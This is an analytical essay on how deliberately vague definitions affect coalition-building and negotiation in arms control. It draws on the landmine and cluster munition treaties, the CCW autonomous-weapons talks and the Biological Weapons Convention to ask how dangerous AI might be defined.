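# Strategic vagueness in defining dangerous AI: when it builds coalitions and when it stalls negotiation

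## What strategic vagueness is and how it changes who joins

Strategic vagueness means deliberately leaving a key term undefined or open so that parties who disagree about its scope can support the same text. Treaty negotiators, legislators and judges all do it. It matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because anyone who wants to limit dangerous AI has to name what should be limited, and the usual terms can each cover a great deal or almost nothing. These include "autonomous weapon", "frontier model" (an AI model at or near the most capable of its time) and "superintelligence" (AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks). A government that would sign a text with a narrow definition may refuse to sign one with a broad definition. If the term stays open, governments on both sides can sign and argue about the boundary later.

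States can agree on how to describe a weapon without agreeing to limit it, as two meetings in Geneva showed in 2026. In September a group of government experts agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which select and attack targets without a human doing so. In November the states that had set up the group still could not agree to negotiate a treaty on these weapons. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reported that Russia refused the word "negotiate" and that the states settled for a decision to "elaborate" an instrument of uncertain legal status.

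Both meetings belonged to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty with 128 parties (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The CCW is a framework convention, so its main text contains general and procedural articles, while the restrictions are in five protocols. These cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. A new rule on autonomous weapons would normally be a sixth protocol. The parties work by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Their Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) discusses autonomous weapons and reports back, but it cannot make law.

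### Ways of leaving a term open

Philosophers call a word "vague" if it has borderline cases. *Vagueness Inconsistency Interpretation* (Soames 2023) gives the example of a statute that makes some vaguely described act a felony. If an act is borderline, even a perfect understanding of the text and complete knowledge of the facts will not establish whether the person committed the crime, but somebody must still decide. Vague words are one of several techniques available to political drafters, and these techniques differ mainly in who gets to decide and when.

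The simplest way to be strategically vague is to use a term without defining it. Its meaning then comes from later practice or from whoever first has to apply it.

Diplomats use the term "constructive ambiguity" for wording that each side can read its own way. Such wording has two definite readings, whereas a vague word has an unclear boundary. Suppose a text bans "drones and missiles that select their own targets". One delegation can tell its parliament that the ban covers all drones, and another that it covers only self-targeting ones, because "that select their own targets" can modify "missiles" alone or both nouns. Sue Biniaz, the US State Department's top environmental lawyer for more than 25 years, catalogued such devices in a list of "punctuation and 30 other ways" in which climate negotiators have resolved differences (Bellinger, 2016, *Climate Change Agreements*).

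A harm-based term defines a category by its bad effect, such as "unacceptable harm", instead of by technical features. Parties can agree that the effect is wrong before they agree on which devices cause it. With a delegated definition, the drafters leave the term open in the main text and give a named body the power to define or update it. Supporters then know who will decide the definition, but not what it will be.

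In a working characterization, by contrast, negotiators agree for now on a fairly specific description but state that it does not bind them on a final definition. The GGE's September 2026 description took this form, which helps explain why states that opposed a treaty could accept it.

### Recruiting, mandates, drafting, enforcement

Vagueness has different effects at different points in a campaign. People who recruit supporters for an open letter or a political declaration ask for little more than a signature, and a term that evokes a shared worry is often enough. It is harder to win a negotiating mandate, the formal decision that sets what kind of text a group of states will negotiate and by when. A reluctant government that does not want to defend the weapon itself can object that nobody knows what the talks would cover. Advocates then have a reason to offer at least a provisional description.

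During drafting, defence ministries and company lawyers want to know which of their existing systems the definition covers. During enforcement, an inspector, a court or a rival state has to decide whether it covers a particular system. A term that helped recruit supporters can fail at either stage, and many signatures on a broad statement are weak evidence that the signatories would accept any given draft.

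### Why an open text attracts signatures, and what it postpones

In 1995 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the best-known account of agreements without shared foundations, which he called "incompletely theorized agreements". Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, distinguishes agreement on abstractions, such as freedom of speech or equality under the law, from agreement on particular doctrines and practices. People who write a constitution depend on the abstract kind, while people who live under one depend more on the particular kind, which lets them settle a concrete case without resolving the underlying theory.

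States with opposed views of what makes a weapon immoral may sign a text against "inhumane weapons" because each can interpret the phrase in its own way. They may also sign a ban on one exactly described device, each for its own reasons. Advocates of vague drafting can cite only the first kind of agreement as support. In his 1995 article, Sunstein observed that people can agree on protecting endangered species while holding quite different theories of why. A treaty therefore calls for a vague term when states disagree about which weapons it should cover, not merely about why to ban them.

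*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) gives a general model of what happens to that disagreement after it has been put off. Two states prefer either of two deals to no deal, but state 1 likes deal *x* better and state 2 likes deal *y* better. A deal at point *z* on a scale from 0 to 1 is worth *z* to state 1 and 1 − *z* to state 2. Each state holds out for the deal it prefers, and whichever gives in first gets the worse deal. They move to an enforcement phase only after one gives in. In that phase, each can gain in the short run by cheating until the other notices.

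In the equilibria where delay occurs, Fearon finds that the expected wait for agreement is

(*x* − *y*) / (*r* [1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)])

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are what each state loses per unit of time without cooperation, and *r* is the rate at which the states discount the future. Some invented numbers give the feel of it. With both costs at 0.5 and a discount rate of 10% a year, a gap of 0.6 between the two deals means an expected wait of about 4.3 years, while a gap of 0.2 means about 1.1 years. Halve the discount rate and both waits double. States that care more about the future find it easier to keep each other honest, and for the same reason they hold out longer over the terms, because they will live with the result for longer.

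Fearon does not discuss vague wording, but the model extends to it fairly easily. An open term lets states sign before they have chosen between *x* and *y*. They still disagree, and unless someone has the authority to settle the matter, the contest of endurance resumes over the definition. An open term may also weaken enforcement. In the model, a deal holds only if the detection lag, the time between cheating and a response, is short enough. If nobody has defined what counts as a breach, other states must first agree that one occurred, which lengthens the lag. Fearon adds that if states expect that no agreement would be enforceable, they have no incentive to bargain seriously, and one of them may as well concede with no intention of complying. A state's quick assent to an unenforceable text is therefore weak evidence that it intends to comply.

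Drafters sometimes choose vague language knowing that it can weaken compliance. *The Value of Vagueness* (Staton and Vanberg 2008) explains why judges write vague opinions despite the finding that other officials are less likely to implement them than clear ones. A judge who is unsure which policy will work can use vague language to leave room for officials, much as a legislature gives an agency discretion. A judge who expects officials to disobey can use it to hide their defiance from the public. But vagueness also removes a main source of pressure to comply, because nobody can show that officials refused a clear order. Treaty drafters have the same two motives, though I suspect these are harder to separate because the governments that write the text must also obey it.

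### What the statistics show

Researchers have tested whether precise treaties deter states from joining, mostly by studying environmental agreements. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) argue in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* that a treaty's "depth" has several components, which scholars should measure separately. An earlier version of the paper describes the data, which cover more than 200 global environmental treaties since 1950. Bernauer and colleagues found that specific obligations reduced participation, but monitoring and enforcement provisions did not. Assistance to members raised participation substantially, and dispute settlement procedures tended to raise it too.

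Spilker and Koubi studied the ratification decisions of 162 countries on 220 environmental treaties between 1950 and 2000. They found that "hard" treaties deter ratification, as do domestic rules that require a legislative supermajority. Their measure of hardness combines several features, so it is weaker evidence about wording alone. The evidence on specificity does support the claim that open wording widens membership, but with limits. Negotiators choose how specific to be partly according to which states are negotiating, and evidence about numerical emissions targets may not apply to the definition of a weapon. The finding on assistance also suggests that drafters can sometimes attract more members by offering assistance instead of vaguer terms.

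What states do after joining also matters, and the best evidence on this comes from human rights. Negotiators save soft wording for burdensome obligations, so if states neglect those obligations, either the wording or the burden could be the cause. *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* (Linos and Pegram, 2016) avoids this problem by studying the Paris Principles, a non-binding 1991 text on how countries should design national human rights institutions, the independent agencies that promote and protect human rights. Fifty people from 35 countries, only a few of them from governments, met for three days. Four of them drafted the text privately, and the meeting adopted it on the last day without debate. The UN General Assembly endorsed it unchanged in 1993. Governments therefore had almost no opportunity to soften wording they disliked.

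Much of the difference in how safeguards were worded was accidental. The drafters knew little about Latin American human rights ombudsmen, for example, so they tended to word features typical of those offices weakly or leave them out. Linos and Pegram coded 22 safeguards in the institutions of 107 countries. The Principles state eight firmly and nine flexibly, and omit five. Before the meeting, existing institutions had 63% of the safeguards that later got firm wording and 64% of those that got flexible wording, and experts rated the two groups as equally hard to implement.

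Among countries that set up an institution after the meeting, the chance of adopting a safeguard was 0.55 if the Principles omitted it and 0.74 if they stated it firmly. Flexible wording did no better than omission. The difference was largest in authoritarian states, where the chance rose from 0.42 for omitted safeguards to 0.81 for firm ones, compared with a rise from 0.60 to 0.73 in democracies. Linos and Pegram also compared institutions founded before and after the meeting. In authoritarian states, the chance of including a flexibly worded safeguard fell from 0.64 to 0.44, while in democracies it barely changed. They treat this comparison as more tentative because the two groups consist of different countries.

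Their explanation is that a government under pressure does what outsiders can check and does less about the rest. Chile's institution, for example, cannot hear individual complaints, which is unusual in Latin America. The minister who introduced the law defended the gap by saying that under the Paris Principles such a power was "not indispensable", as Linos and Pegram recount in Good Authority, a political science site.

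This is strong evidence about flexible language in general but weaker evidence about undefined terms, because Linos and Pegram count vague, optional and conditional wording together. In the Principles, the difference is mostly between "shall" and "may", and a state that declines an option is not exploiting a vague term. The study also doesn't show how vagueness affects who joins, because a General Assembly resolution addresses every state without any of them needing to join.

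### The case for precision

People who must obey a rule need to know in advance what it forbids. *Vagueness and Nondelegation* (Ogale, 2022) recounts how the US Supreme Court applied this principle in *Sessions v. Dimaya* and *United States v. Davis*, striking down provisions of the federal criminal code as void for vagueness. The doctrine protects people from punishment for conduct they could not have known was criminal, and it prevents police and prosecutors from deciding case by case what counts as a crime. A company about to train an expensive AI model, or an arms maker halfway through a design, also needs to know what is forbidden. Without a clear boundary, a cautious firm may give up harmless work while a bold one carries on.

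Precision also makes verification possible. Linos and Pegram use the example of a duty to destroy 1,000 tons of a dangerous chemical. A state that destroys 500 tons has plainly fallen short. If the duty is to destroy "substantial quantities", that state can keep claiming it is in compliance while others dispute it. Precise wording also helps a state that has complied to prove it.

Vagueness also creates a risk of capture. Whoever later defines a vague term holds the power that the drafters declined to use, and the parties with the most at stake have the lawyers and the patience to influence the result. Regulators may also exploit vagueness themselves. American courts long deferred to an agency's reading of its own regulations, a practice called *Auer* deference, and critics said that it encouraged agencies to write vague rules and interpret them later as they pleased. Daniel Walters's *The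 Self-Delegation False Alarm* tested this claim using the texts of federal rules from 1982 to 2016, and found no measurable increase in vagueness in response to the doctrine. That finding does not settle whether outside interests influence how vague rules are interpreted once they exist.

The reply to all three arguments is that vague terms can be clarified later. Blackman (2011), in *Pildes on Vague Law Generating Stable Outcomes*, quotes the law professor Rick Pildes on vague constitutional rulings that produced stable practice because other institutions responded with clear rules. Pildes's example is *Caperton v. Massey*, a case about when a judge must step aside. The Chief Justice, dissenting, listed 40 situations that the majority's standard did not resolve. Gennaioli and Ponzetto, in *Optimally Vague Contracts and the Law*, reach a similar result for private contracts. In their model,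 the best contract contains vague clauses even when courts are very imperfect, and each dispute over such a clause adds a precedent that later parties can use. Both arguments rely on institutions that keep deciding cases. The CCW has no court, and any one of its parties can keep a question unanswered indefinitely.

### Five parties and one boundary

In an invented example of the trade-off, five parties want to limit a category of technology, and they want its boundary at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 respectively. Each signs if it expects the final boundary to be, on average, at most 1 away from its own choice.

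| Boundary the party wants | Distance from a precise text at 3 | Open text, all boundaries equally likely | Open text, 60% on own boundary and 10% on each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| **Signatures** | **3** | **0** | **5** |

A precise text that sets the boundary at 3 gets three signatures, the most any precise text can get. An open text gets none if every party thinks each boundary is equally likely, because even the middle party then expects the final boundary to be 1.2 away from its own. It gets all five if each party gives its own boundary a 60% chance, the lowest chance at which the outer parties will sign. At 50%, the open text gets the same three signatures as the precise one.

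Those beliefs cannot all be right, since the five parties' chances of getting their own way add up to 300%. If the parties at 1 and 5 shared the same expectations, at least one of them would stay out. The boundary's distances from 1 and 5 always add up to 4, so at least one of the two would expect it to be 2 or more away. In this example, leaving the boundary open enlarges the coalition only when the members disagree about what they have signed. Real parties have other reasons to sign that the example leaves out, such as a seat at the drafting table or the right to withdraw.

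Suppose the parties later vote on fixing the meaning at 3. Under majority voting, the three middle parties carry the proposal. The outer two want to leave, and a treaty binds only states that consent to it, so the coalition may shrink to the three that would have joined under a precise text at the start. But an outer party stays if quitting would harm it as much, through damaged reputation or lost benefits, as accepting the extra unit of distance. In that case, starting with an open text has permanently added a member. The required majority also matters. Treaty conferences adopt texts by a two-thirds vote unless the states choose another rule, and three votes out of five fall short of that.

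Under a consensus rule, the precise text at 3 fails at once because either outer party can block it. Every other precise text also fails, since each possible boundary has at least two opponents. The open text passes, but nobody can then complete it, because any party can also veto a definition. This benefits a party that wants no limits at all. It can sign, attend every meeting and object to each definition in turn, without ever having to defend the technology. Members who want a boundary can keep conceding in the hope of bringing the objector along, or they can take the text to another forum and negotiate without the objector.

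## Landmines and cluster munitions, 1995–2008

States that wanted to ban a weapon have twice given up on the CCW and its consensus rule and written a treaty elsewhere. They adopted the first treaty, on anti-personnel landmines, in Oslo in September 1997 and signed it in Ottawa that December. They adopted the second in Dublin in May 2008. It bans cluster munitions, which are shells, rockets and bombs that open in the air and scatter smaller explosives called submunitions. The landmine campaign asked for a total ban and worked to remove a vague word from the definition. The cluster munition campaign got governments to sign up to a phrase that nobody had defined, then spent 15 months settling what it meant.

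### "Primarily designed"

In 1995 and 1996 the CCW's parties revised their weak 1980 rules on mines. The new text, *Amended Protocol II*, defines an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". The protocol allowed these mines but required states to make them detectable and, unless soldiers laid them in fenced and monitored fields, to fit them with mechanisms that destroy or deactivate them after a time. States could delay meeting those standards for up to nine years. The word "primarily" mattered because a mine outside the definition escaped most of these limits.

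Governments had a respectable reason for wanting the word "primarily". Armies fit many anti-tank mines with anti-handling devices, which set off the mine when somebody tries to lift or disarm it. Because a person causes that explosion, a strict reader could call such a mine an anti-personnel mine. On the day the conference adopted the protocol, Germany read out a statement for 20 states, including the US, Britain, Canada and Norway. According to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the (First Part) of the 14th Meeting* (1996), they understood "primarily" to clarify that an anti-vehicle mine does not become an anti-personnel mine by carrying such a device. Austria, which wrote the drafts of the Ottawa treaty, recorded the same understanding of the protocol in July 1998, according to the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank.

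Campaigners feared that governments would stretch the word "primarily" much further. Some mines serve two purposes. A government could say that a device exists mainly to protect anti-tank mines or to slow the repair of a runway, and then argue that the rules on anti-personnel mines do not apply, even if a footstep will set the device off. Outsiders cannot easily check a designer's main purpose. The same difficulty arose again in 2026, when negotiators refused to define autonomous weapons by purpose.

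The same review conference had dealt with purpose differently a few months earlier. Its October 1995 protocol on blinding lasers covers laser weapons designed to blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". It therefore applies to dual-purpose lasers, whereas the rule on mines arguably did not cover dual-purpose mines. No army yet depended on blinding lasers, but the conference president remarked that many states considered anti-personnel mines an indispensable military asset.

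Few delegations were happy with the outcome in Geneva. Mexico and 34 other states had proposed a complete ban, but the conference president thought most states still opposed one. Ireland's delegate said the text was the most the conference could achieve by consensus. Canada confirmed in its closing statement that it would host a meeting in Ottawa for governments and campaigners who wanted a ban.

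### One exception, and the ones the US asked for

At that meeting, in October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged governments to finish a treaty by the end of 1997. Support grew from about 50 governments to more than 100, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention (2017) anniversary brochure. Austria circulated three complete drafts in roughly six months. In Brussels in June 1997, 154 countries attended a conference and 97 signed a declaration calling for negotiations on the Austrian draft, according to a treaty summary on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu. These governments could already read the campaign's central text when they joined.

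*Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (Velin, 1997) counts 90 full participants and 32 observers at the final negotiation, based on the conference lists. The negotiators struck out "primarily", then added a sentence saying that a mine designed for vehicles is not an anti-personnel mine merely because it has an anti-handling device. That sentence follows the German statement of 1996 almost word for word. In effect, the negotiators kept the meaning that 20 governments had given "primarily" but removed the word itself, which lawyers might have interpreted differently.

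The concession still carried a risk, because a sensitive anti-handling device can kill someone who disturbs the mine by accident. To limit this risk, the treaty defines an anti-handling device as one that activates when someone tampers with the mine or otherwise disturbs it on purpose. Governments and campaigners still disagree about whether the treaty covers every anti-vehicle mine with a fuse so sensitive that a passer-by can set it off, or only those designed to be set off that way.

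Another loose phrase remained in the treaty, which lets states keep the "minimum number absolutely necessary" of mines for training deminers. Campaigners objected that it gave no figure. Several delegations said the phrase meant a couple of thousand, but one observer told Velin that Italy had spoken elsewhere of 200,000.

On 18 August 1997, two weeks before the talks opened, the US announced that it would take part. Leklem reported in the journal of the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, that the US wanted an exception for the Korean Peninsula and a new definition of a mine that would exclude some of its anti-tank systems. The Institute for Policy Studies describes a package of five amendments that also included an optional nine-year delay and an opt-out clause.

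The definition mattered because the US had packs that dropped anti-tank and anti-personnel mines together, so that the anti-personnel mines protected the anti-tank mines from soldiers on foot. US negotiators proposed to count an anti-personnel mine as an anti-handling device if it lay "near" an anti-tank mine. One negotiator compared the idea to "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow". The other delegations had already allowed an exception for anti-handling devices, and accepting the proposal would have extended it to a whole class of banned mines without anyone having defined "near".

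The Arms Control Association reported that the US later gave up the Korean exception and sought a nine-year deferral instead, which would have let it keep stockpiling mines there. Australia, Germany and Spain were willing to support some of its demands. But the rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority, and the African states, about a third of the participants, opposed any exception as a bloc. The chair never called a vote. Velin writes that the US withdrew rather than force one it knew it would lose. Delegates had also worked out that China and Russia would not sign any clear ban, so a concession to the US would have added only the US signature.

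President Clinton said he could not "in good conscience" add his country's name to the mine ban treaty (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 1997). About 125 states signed it in December, according to a U.S. Congress committee report, which noted that China and Russia had also stayed out.

### "Unacceptable harm"

Cluster munitions harm civilians during an attack, because the submunitions cover a wide area, and afterwards, because many fail to explode on impact and can go off later when someone disturbs them. Manufacturers had begun to sell models with self-destruct mechanisms that were supposed to leave few duds, so a government could condemn cluster munitions in general and sincerely believe that its own were acceptable.

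Israel's heavy use of cluster munitions in southern Lebanon in the summer of 2006 made the issue urgent. That November, at a CCW review conference, 25 states called for a ban on cluster munitions that pose "serious humanitarian hazards". The main users of the weapons wanted only more discussion. The European Union proposed a compromise mandate, but the head of the US delegation dismissed it as too "vague", according to Borrie (2009), in *Unacceptable Harm*, a history of the negotiations by a UN researcher who attended many of them. Norway then announced its own conference.

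The phrase "cluster munitions that cause unacceptable harm to civilians" had settled a disagreement among campaigners before it made the conference succeed. The Cluster Munition Coalition, an alliance of non-governmental organisations, met in Suffolk in January 2007. Several members wanted to demand a total ban, but Human Rights Watch and Mines Action Canada thought that more governments would support a ban on "inaccurate and unreliable" models. They compromised on prohibiting those that cause "unacceptable harm", though Borrie writes that nobody present seems to have liked the wording much.

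A month later the same words appeared in the Oslo Conference on Cluster Munitions' *Declaration* (2007). Norway's invitation had referred to "those" cluster munitions that cause unacceptable harm, which clearly meant only some of them. The draft declaration dropped "those", so a reader could take the clause to describe all cluster munitions. The change worried British and other European officials. Swissinfo quoted the declaration with "those" put back in.

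Of the 49 governments at the conference, 46 joined the declaration. Japan, Poland and Romania did not, and the US, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan did not attend. The 46 meant very different things by it. Mexico wanted a total ban, as did many states that owned no cluster munitions. Germany wanted to protect a new generation of weapons with sensors that seek out single vehicles. Sweden and Switzerland expected to keep their arsenals because the weapons in them supposedly had tiny failure rates. Britain had coined the term "dumb cluster munitions" for the ones it would scrap, and did not include its newer Israeli-designed M85 among them.

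According to Borrie, the Norwegian hosts had to persuade both camps that the ambiguity was constructive and that nobody could improve on it before the conference ended. The rest of the declaration was specific, promising a legally binding treaty by 2008 and naming the cities where states would meet to write it.

| Meeting | States | The definition at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, November 2006 | 25 joined the declaration | Weapon described, harmful subset left open |
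| Oslo, February 2007 | 49 attended, 46 joined | "Unacceptable harm", undefined |
| Lima, May 2007 | 68 attended | Broad draft of what to prohibit |
| Vienna, December 2007 | 138 registered | Everything banned, with three blanks for exceptions |
| Wellington, February 2008 | 124 attended | One blank left |
| Dublin, May 2008 | 107 adopted the treaty | Final text |
| Oslo, December 2008 | 94 signed | Final text |

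The number of states at the talks roughly doubled between Lima and Vienna, after the organisers circulated a stricter text. Many of the newcomers were developing countries, some of which had unexploded submunitions on their own territory. The firmer definition evidently did not deter these states from attending, although attending committed them to little and the organisers had worked hard to bring them in.

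### Moving the burden of proof

Negotiators could close the gap in the declaration in two ways. They could sort cluster munitions into good and bad ones, as the states with stockpiles expected, or they could define the weapon broadly, ban it, and make anyone who wanted an exception argue for it. The campaigners pressed for the second method, definition by exclusion. Their coordinator, Thomas Nash, wrote to the organising governments in October 2007 that sorting would confirm the belief that some cluster munitions were good, whereas exclusion would require more evidence from those who held that belief.

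The text for Vienna followed his advice. Article 1 dropped "unacceptable harm" and banned cluster munitions under any circumstances. Article 2 defined them as munitions that release explosive submunitions, then added "It does not mean the following", followed by three lettered blanks for exceptions. About 15 states, mostly US allies and known to diplomats as the "like-minded", now had to fill those blanks in front of the other states.

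Governments that wanted to exempt some cluster munitions from a ban had trouble justifying it. At an expert meeting in Montreux that April, a Swiss official was asked how his country could be so sure its M85s were reliable, and he eventually answered that they were assembled in Switzerland. In Vienna, Norwegian People's Aid, the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment and Colin King, a British bomb disposal expert, presented a study of M85s with self-destruct mechanisms that Israel had fired into Lebanon. The official failure rate was about 1%, but evidence on the ground suggested a rate roughly ten times higher. France, Britain and others tried to use the International Committee of the Red Cross's words "inaccurate" and "unreliable" as the test for what to ban. The Red Cross delegation replied that those words described virtually every cluster munition ever used.

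Negotiators in Vienna filled two blanks with uncontroversial items such as flares and smoke, and left the last, paragraph (c), for Dublin. Borrie (2008), in *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won*, recounts how Don MacKay, the New Zealand ambassador in charge of the definition, heard every proposal in open session and often asked King for a technical opinion. Many delegates knew that most of the proposed criteria were pretexts for keeping whatever the proposer had stockpiled.

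### The five tests in Article 2(2)(c)

The treaty defines a cluster munition as a conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. It excludes harmless or specialised types, such as smoke dispensers and air-defence weapons. Under paragraph (c), a weapon that scatters explosives to hit ground targets is exempt only if it passes all five tests below. The table applies them to the M85 in a British artillery shell, the M73 in a helicopter rocket, and BONUS, a French-Swedish artillery shell.

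| Test | M85 shell | M73 rocket | BONUS shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten submunitions | 49: fails | 9: passes | 2: passes |
| Each weighs more than 4 kg | About 0.3 kg: fails | About 0.5 kg: fails | About 6.5 kg: passes |
| Each detects and engages a single target object | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism | Mechanical: fails | Fails | Passes |
| Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature | Fails | Fails | Passes |
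| **Result** | **Banned** | **Banned** | **Allowed** |

The cap on numbers limits the area one shell can cover. The minimum weight rules out small bomblets, however advanced. Under the third test, a submunition must seek a target such as a tank instead of exploding wherever it lands. If it finds none, the self-destruct mechanism should blow it up. If that fails, a component such as a battery runs down, so the dud cannot explode.

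The M73 shows why a weapon had to pass every test to escape the ban. Its rocket carries nine submunitions, so a limit on number alone would not have banned it, and Britain fought hard to keep it. Norway had proposed a weight test, with support from France and the campaigners. MacKay's draft at the end of the first week did not include one, but it was restored in the second week.

None of the tests includes a failure rate. Germany had wanted to permit models with a dud rate below 1%, but the rate depends on soil, weather, age and how soldiers fire the weapon, and factory figures had proved unreliable in Lebanon. An inspector can, however, count submunitions and weigh one. The phrase "unacceptable harm" remains only in the preamble, which, in the UK Government's printed text, reaffirms the Oslo Declaration.

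A harsher reading is that the producers of sensor weapons got the exemption they wanted. Paragraph (c) exempts BONUS and Germany's similar SMArt 155. The states that wanted no exceptions, whom the organisers called "teetotallers", opposed the paragraph on principle to the end. But those states did get a ban on nearly all the cluster munitions that armies had dropped on civilians, with no transition period for continued use.

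In the last days of the Dublin conference, Britain announced that it would give up all its cluster munitions, but it still had to settle what would happen to American stocks at US bases on British territory. It had asked for an explicit right to host forces that use the weapon, which most delegations rejected. The conference president offered a paragraph on joint operations that did not mention hosting, and Britain accepted it. The states thus resolved the ambiguity about the weapon but created a smaller one about bases. Parties still disagree over whether they may let an ally store or move cluster munitions on their soil.

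### The rival protocol and the states that left

Meanwhile, the parties to the CCW were holding their own talks on cluster munitions. In November 2007 they agreed to "negotiate a proposal", a phrase that did not commit them to a treaty. Russia said that states could not even agree on a definition, and doubted that there was a basis for negotiating. By early 2008 the talks had produced a one-page working definition with 40 pairs of square brackets, which mark disputed text, and more than 50 possible readings.

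The CCW effort ended without agreement in November 2011. The US and other states with large stockpiles backed a draft protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and let states keep using many later ones. About 50 states, most of them committed to the Dublin treaty, objected that it would give new legal support to weapons they had just outlawed. They could block it because the CCW required consensus, a rule that had for years worked against the ban's supporters. Vagueness did not cause the failure, since a production date is about as precise as a boundary can be.

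The US, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel have joined neither treaty, and some members have recently left. Lithuania withdrew from the cluster munition convention in March 2025, the first country to do so. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the landmine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026, citing the threat from Russia, which they all border. They understood what the treaty banned and wanted to have mines again, and did not complain that its definition was unclear.

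Ukraine could not follow them out of the landmine treaty, because a state that is at war when its six months' notice of withdrawal ends must remain a party until the war is over. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, which the text does not provide for. In 1997 the US had asked for a right to withdraw if attacked, but the other negotiators refused.

### Did vagueness build these coalitions?

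The best evidence that leaving the definition open helped build the coalition comes from seven governments. On the last day of the Oslo conference in 2007, campaigners feared that Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, South Africa and Britain would not join the declaration. All seven did, and they later joined the convention too. Like the outer parties in the five-party example, several had expected to win the argument over the definition. By the time they lost it, leaving had become embarrassing. British ministers were under pressure from newspapers and campaigners, and retired generals had written to *The Times* urging them to give the weapons up.

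Other cases point the opposite way. Egypt and Finland unexpectedly endorsed the vague declaration, but neither joined the convention. Japan refused to endorse the declaration, kept attending the talks under pressure from its own press, and ratified the more precise convention in 2009. The landmine campaign doubled its support in a year while offering governments a clear ban with no geographic exceptions. An open term was evidently not necessary, and its effect in 2007 was to bring a particular group of hesitant US allies into the talks.

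The outcome depended heavily on the decision rule. In June 2007 the European Union proposed that the CCW, too, should negotiate a ban on cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". The wording was the same as in Oslo, and many of the same diplomats were present, but the parties in Geneva watered the proposal down. In Dublin, the rules allowed a vote, and the president told delegates on the first day that they would adopt a convention by the end of the following week. The comparison isn't clean, because the CCW also included Russia, China and others who wanted no new limits, but it was the consensus rule that allowed them to block the rest.

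Committed lead states mattered at least as much. Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway, Peru and the Holy See chaired the meetings and kept control of the draft. When the like-minded states demanded changes in Wellington, MacKay refused to negotiate text there and put their proposals in a separate compendium. The organisers could fairly safely leave a phrase undefined because they would control the draft when it came time to define it.

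Visible victims helped both campaigns, and their absence has hurt the later campaign on autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Goussac (2025), in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, suggest that a lack of public outrage may explain the slow response to early warnings about those weapons. Visible victims are not essential, though, since states banned blinding lasers by consensus in 1995, before any army had fielded them. In the cluster munition talks, the victims and contaminated fields also provided evidence for judging what counted as "unacceptable harm". Deminers in Lebanon, for example, could count the M85 submunitions in an orchard that had failed to explode.

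## Biological weapons and space weapons

Nobody can tell by looking at a flask of anthrax bacteria whether it belongs to a vaccine project or a weapons programme, whereas a deminer can recognise a submunition on sight. Satellites pose the same problem as the flask. In 1972 states signed a ban on biological weapons that did not list any specific weapons. In 1981 the Soviet Union proposed a ban on weapons in space, and governments still disagree about what a space weapon is.

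### A ban that turns on purpose

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. It also covers equipment designed to deliver them for hostile purposes. Lawyers call this test of purpose the general-purpose criterion. Under it, a laboratory may keep a few grams of anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine but may not grow several hundred kilograms, because no vaccine project needs that much.

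The BWC requires the holder of a biological agent to have a peaceful purpose that justifies both the type and the amount. A government therefore cannot escape the ban by naming some other main use, the loophole in the 1996 landmine rules.

The wording came from a British draft of 1969. NTI, a US research group, recounts that the draft also separated biological weapons from the harder problem of chemical ones. The wording let governments avoid arguing over every germ and keep their medical research. The law professor Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov notes in an introduction for the UN's legal library that the General Assembly approved the convention by 110 votes to none. The wording does not fully explain this support, since the US had already renounced its own biological weapons in 1969 and the convention provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union joined and secretly ran a huge weapons programme,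 much as Fearon's model would predict for a deal that nobody can enforce.

Because Article I applies to agents "whatever their origin or method of production", the criterion covers genetically engineered bacteria, which scientists first made in 1973, and toxins synthesised from scratch, without any amendment. A list written in 1972 would have omitted both, which is partly why campaigners against autonomous weapons later cited the convention as a precedent.

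### Lists, thresholds and the failure of 2001

A state that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia, China and the US each have a veto. In September 1994 the parties set up an Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a protocol that would strengthen the convention. The group held 24 sessions between January 1995 and August 2001, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute.

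The group's mandate was itself a text that each side could sign for its own reasons. *The BWC Protocol* (Ward, 2004) describes how states assembled it. Western governments wanted measures to promote compliance, and the mandate also included confidence-building measures. Russia would support it only if it included work on "definitions of terms and objective criteria". The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of developing countries, insisted on a section on trade and scientific cooperation. Ward, who was deputy head of the US delegation until February 2001, writes that Western diplomats told themselves they would deal with the unwelcome parts later. They were never able to do so because the group worked by consensus.

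In 1995 Russia proposed to define more than a dozen terms, including "biological weapon", "hostile purposes" and "armed conflict". A Canadian delegate asked whether the Soviet Union had broken the convention because it did not know what the words meant. Russia also wanted a definitive list of dangerous agents, and threshold quantities below which other states would assume a facility complied.

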